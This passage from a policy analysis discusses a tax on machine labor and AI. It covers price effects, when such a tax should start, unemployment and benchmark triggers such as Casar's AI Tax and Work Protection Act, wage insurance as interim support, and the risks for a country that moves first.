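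If prices fell, a tax on the replaced wage would still raise the same number of dollars, and those dollars would buy more. But in a competitive market the tax is part of the price, as in the house example. Suppose machines eliminate $24,000 of wages from the $30,000 that the adult spends on things machines could make. A 30% tax on those wages would add $7,200 to the new price, so the same standard of living would cost $33,200 instead of $26,000.

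The government needs $5,760 of that $7,200 to replace the taxes on the lost wages, which leaves $1,440 toward an income of $33,200. A higher rate would raise more but cancel more of the price cut. At 100%, the tax would collect the full $24,000 and nothing would get cheaper.

A land tax would avoid this problem. It can't reduce the amount of land, so owners can pass little of it on to tenants. It would also collect some of the money that people save on cheap machine work and then spend bidding for locations. Ellison's proposal, as reported, doesn't include a land tax, though Altman's 2021 plan did.

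## Deciding when to start

A tax on machine labor raises little money while machines do little of the work. Ellison expects the shift to machine labor to take more than a decade, but he gave no date for the tax or the first payment, so Congress would have to choose both dates.

### The cost of bad timing

If Congress starts the tax when machines have taken over 1% of paid work, a rate of 30% of the replaced wage would raise about $49 billion a year. If the displaced workers haven't found other jobs, $39 billion of that would only make up for the taxes they used to pay, leaving $36 a year for each adult. The tax office would still need wage schedules, a register of robots and trained inspectors.

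An early tax also discourages investment the most, because new machines tend to be expensive. A tax of 30% of the housekeeper's $28 hourly wage would add $8.40 an hour to the cost of a robot. Zak Kidd's hotel would still use a robot that costs $2 an hour, but not one that costs $25, which would have saved it only $3 an hour without the tax. Stopping automation that saves so little does little harm, as Acemoglu and colleagues argue, unless manufacturers need early sales to learn how to make cheaper robots.

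If machines took over another 1% of paid work each year, the displaced workers found no other work, and Congress waited five years, about 8 million jobs would be gone and the government would have lost roughly $590 billion in taxes before the first payment. With that delay, Rebelo and colleagues' robot tax, which fades as older workers retire, would also miss many of the people it is meant to help.

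In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point to the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, when much of the policy debate took place only after the damage had become entrenched. They also warn that if AI's gains go mainly to owners of capital, waiting for proof could rule out some policies, because those owners will have become more powerful. But waiting would let Congress aim its response at problems that have actually appeared.

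### Schedules and triggers

The simplest approach is a fixed schedule. Congress could set the tax at 3% of the replaced wage in 2031 and add three points a year until it reached 30% in 2040. Companies could plan for it, and they would gain nothing by buying robots early, because the tax would apply every year to both old and new machines. But the rate would rise on schedule regardless of what happened to jobs. If machines did half of all work by 2031, the government would collect 3% when it needed 24% just to replace the lost labor taxes.

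A constant rate on the replaced wage adjusts better, since revenue grows with automation without a new vote. Casar makes a similar case for taxing AI directly, saying in a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the thing he wants to tax "would grow as unemployment grows". In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a release from his office, the computer scientist Serena Booth adds that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley turns out to be wrong about job losses. But revenue from a tax on AI sales would match job losses only roughly, because customers may spend more on AI for reasons unrelated to jobs, or spend less because it has become cheaper.

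Congress could also pass the law now and have it take effect, or become stricter, when an official statistic crosses a set level. Legislators then wouldn't need a forecast or have to reach agreement during a crisis, but they would have to find a statistic that responds to automation and little else.

### Greg Casar's bill

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on August 6. It would impose a small tax starting a year after enactment, with a trigger that raises the rate.

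Companies that develop large AI models, modify them or sell access to them would owe the larger of two amounts. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, these are 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process and 3% of what they charge for AI services, including some deals with related companies. A company with $10 billion in AI sales would owe $300 million. If it also ran a free chatbot, and all the tokens it processed had a market value of $20 billion, it would owe $400 million instead. Casar told the Times that taxing the higher amount stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

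A business that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers would owe the tax if it used the model to cut its labor costs. This would close part of the loophole for self-hosted AI, but the tax office would again have to determine why a company cut its staff.

The trigger for raising the tax is U-4, an unemployment measure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026). The official unemployment rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one. U-4 also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them, and it usually runs a few tenths of a point higher. The tax rates stay at 2% and 3% while U-4 is at or below 5.0%, and rise by a formula above that. The threshold is low by historical standards, since official unemployment has averaged more than 5% in most years since 1948.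 An ordinary recession would therefore raise the tax even if AI had nothing to do with it.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and home building. The jobs would be at least 30 hours a week and come with health insurance. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training. A 3% tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion in AI sales, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each. In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

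Casar's proposal would not provide a universal income. He told the Times that he finds "a small universal basic income for everyone dystopic" because Americans want to work. Congress could still use his trigger for Ellison's tax and payment, since the trigger does not depend on how the government spends the money.

The House has referred the bill to two committees and has not voted on it. All four of its sponsors are Democrats. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so Casar will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

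### Unemployment as a trigger

Other proposals use different thresholds. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has planned a bill that would start a government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). A Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), would extend unemployment benefits after a rise of half a percentage point in unemployment, whatever the starting level.

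Anthropic (2026) published a framework with three tiers based on the unemployment rate. The first, at about 5%, covers preparation, and the second, at about 10%, expands income support. New taxes on AI appear only in the third, when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks.

The table shows how many more people would have to be looking for work to set off each trigger, starting from November 2026's unemployment rate of 4.0%.

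| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Additional unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate benefits bill | 0.5 points above a recent low | Longer unemployment benefits | about 0.9 million |
| Casar's bill | U-4 above 5.0% | Higher tax on AI companies | at most 1.7 million |
| Schatz's planned bill | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Government-wide response | about 2.6 million |
| Anthropic, second tier | About 10% | More income support and retraining | about 10 million |
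| Anthropic, third tier | Above historical peaks (about 25% in 1933) | New taxes, possibly on AI | about 36 million |

Anthropic would have to pay some of those taxes, so it has an interest in a high threshold for starting them. But its own reasoning supports an earlier start. It wants the government to give people investment accounts before disruption is visible, because investments take time to grow. It also complains that the existing triggers for longer unemployment benefits can take effect late. A machine-labor tax takes time to set up too.

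A trigger based on a rise in unemployment suits recessions but could miss a slow shift. If unemployment rises by 0.03 percentage points a month, a trigger that compares the current rate with the lowest in the past year never goes off, even after ten years, when unemployment has gone from 4.0% to 7.6%.

The latest figures show a bigger weakness, which is that unemployment can fall even as employers cut jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but unemployment fell because people left the labor force. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that most people who want work already have it, while others were alarmed.

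A year earlier, unemployment was 4.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025). If the million people who have left the labor force since then were still looking for work, the rate would again be about 4.6%. Many of them probably retired or left for other reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI did lead people to stop looking for work, the official rate would fall when it ought to rise, and U-4 would count only some of them.

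Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* suggests watching hiring and labor force participation instead, because young people who can't find a first job may never enter the unemployment figures. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will displace more than 9% of American workers, about 15 million people, over a ten-year transition. Yet Goldman researchers have also estimated that unemployment will rise by only half a percentage point during the transition, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Together, these forecasts imply that Casar's and Schatz's triggers might not go off. That would be reasonable if displaced workers found equally good jobs, but the triggers would also fail to go off if those workers took large pay cuts.

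### Other possible triggers

Layoffs that companies blame on AI seem more directly relevant. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide hire more than 5 million people a month. Even if none of the 208,000 had found another job, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher. The count leaves out jobs that companies quietly stopped filling, and it includes layoffs wrongly blamed on AI ("AI washing"). Using it as a trigger would encourage companies to relabel layoffs, as a tax on layoffs would.

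Congress is considering ways to collect better data. Osmonbekov describes a bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, though the reports would still rely on the employer's explanation. Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions about AI to federal surveys, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Employers would have less reason to give misleading survey answers if no tax depended on those answers.

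Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start buying company shares when capital's share of national income passes a preset level. That level would be hard to agree on because measures of labor's share differ. The Cato Institute (2026) finds that labor's share of net income is still fluctuating around its average of 69%, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure fell to a record low in the second quarter. If purchases were set to start when labor's share fell below its previous low, they might already have started or might be years away, depending on the measure.

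Tests of what machines can do would give the earliest warning. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), where the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In the year or so between those results, official unemployment fell.

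A trigger based on the index could start the tax long before many people lost their jobs, because a client whose AI does acceptable work on four projects in ten still needs someone to find and redo the other six. AI companies also decide which models to test and release, and they would have a reason to hold back a model whose score would raise their taxes. The index covers only work done on a computer.

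For physical work, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on about 40. Whether Mercedes-Benz buys many more robots depends on whether they are cheaper than workers, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

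The most usable trigger is probably the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, averaged over a year. This share falls when people give up looking for work, it leaves out most students and retirees, and companies can't change it by relabeling a layoff. But it would miss falling pay, and it drops in every recession. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession, so it is hard to tell during a recession how much of the drop is due to automation.

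Congress could start the tax only if the employment share falls while the economy is growing, so that most recessions would not trigger it. If a recession speeds up automation, however, the tax would start a year or two late. That delay matters less if a small tax is already in place, as in Casar's bill, and officials only have to raise the rate.

### Forecasts and Ellison's decade

Ellison's timetable puts the shift after 2036, but some forecasters expect machines to be capable of it much sooner. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Transformer cites Amodei's prediction that unemployment could reach 20% within five years. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Casar quotes Bill Gates as saying that within ten years people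 won't be needed "for most things".

The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Musk forecasts that work will be optional in 10 to 20 years, or between 2036 and 2046. ITIF thinks permanent mass displacement is highly unlikely at any date.

Ellison's forecast is therefore close to the middle among those who expect the shift at all, and at least six years later than the earliest. Part of the gap exists because the forecasters are predicting different things. Patel's date is for what AI will be able to do, and hospitals may take many more years to buy surgical robots and get permission to use them.

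The range of forecasts matters more to a legislature than the middle one. Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel, but still put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. A tax that Congress planned for 2037 would then be eight years late. If ITIF is right, a tax on a fixed schedule would penalize useful machines for no reason, while one tied to a trigger would never take effect.

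### Insurance in the meantime

People who lose their jobs before the tax can fund a universal income will need other support. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the economist Litan offers a costed plan for protecting workers from disruption by AI. Litan had earlier promoted wage insurance in *Wage insurance* (2016).

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a worse job after losing a better one. Until Congress let it lapse in 2022, the United States had a version for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. By that formula, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year, before any cap. If a million such workers qualified each year and collected for two years, the benefit would cost about $20 billion a year. Paying every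 adult $1,000 a month would cost about 160 times as much.

Wage insurance pays only after a person starts a new job, so it rewards going back to work. Dynan and colleagues cite studies in which eligible workers were more likely to find jobs than similar ineligible workers and earned about as much in the long run. Anthropic also favors wage insurance, alongside tax credits for employers who retain workers, but notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

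Past aid for workers displaced by trade gives reason for caution. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that the aid failed to reach many of them. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, argue that such programs did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder than proving that imports did. Dynan and colleagues suggest relying on visible signs such as mass layoffs or a shrinking occupation. This would admit some people whom AI never affected, but no one would have to prove that AI caused a particular layoff.

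Wage insurance pays nothing to a person who finds no job, so it can't replace a universal income if jobs become permanently scarce. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, addresses this with two programs. One gives workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other guarantees an income if joblessness lasts. This suits Ellison's timetable better than a single starting date, because the cheap program can begin at once and the expensive one can start when the revenue is available.

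### Moving first

A country that introduces the tax alone risks losing investment. Dynan and colleagues warn that because capital can move abroad, higher taxes on it raise less revenue and do more damage to growth unless governments coordinate. Suppose a car factory replaces a worker who earns $60,000 a year with a robot that costs $40,000. A 30% tax on the replaced wage brings the robot's cost to $58,000, while a foreign competitor with the same robot still pays $40,000. If the two sell to the same customers, the next factory will probably be built abroad.

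The risk is much smaller for hotels and hospitals, which have to be where their guests and patients are. A government that wanted to go first could start by taxing them and add factories once its trading partners had a similar tax or it had a working border charge. Until then, hotel guests and patients would fund the universal income, and factory owners would contribute nothing.

Oberson told Transformer that a tax on AI should be global, and he expects a global tax to take years. Governments that want one by 2037 would have to start negotiating well before they know whether they will need it.
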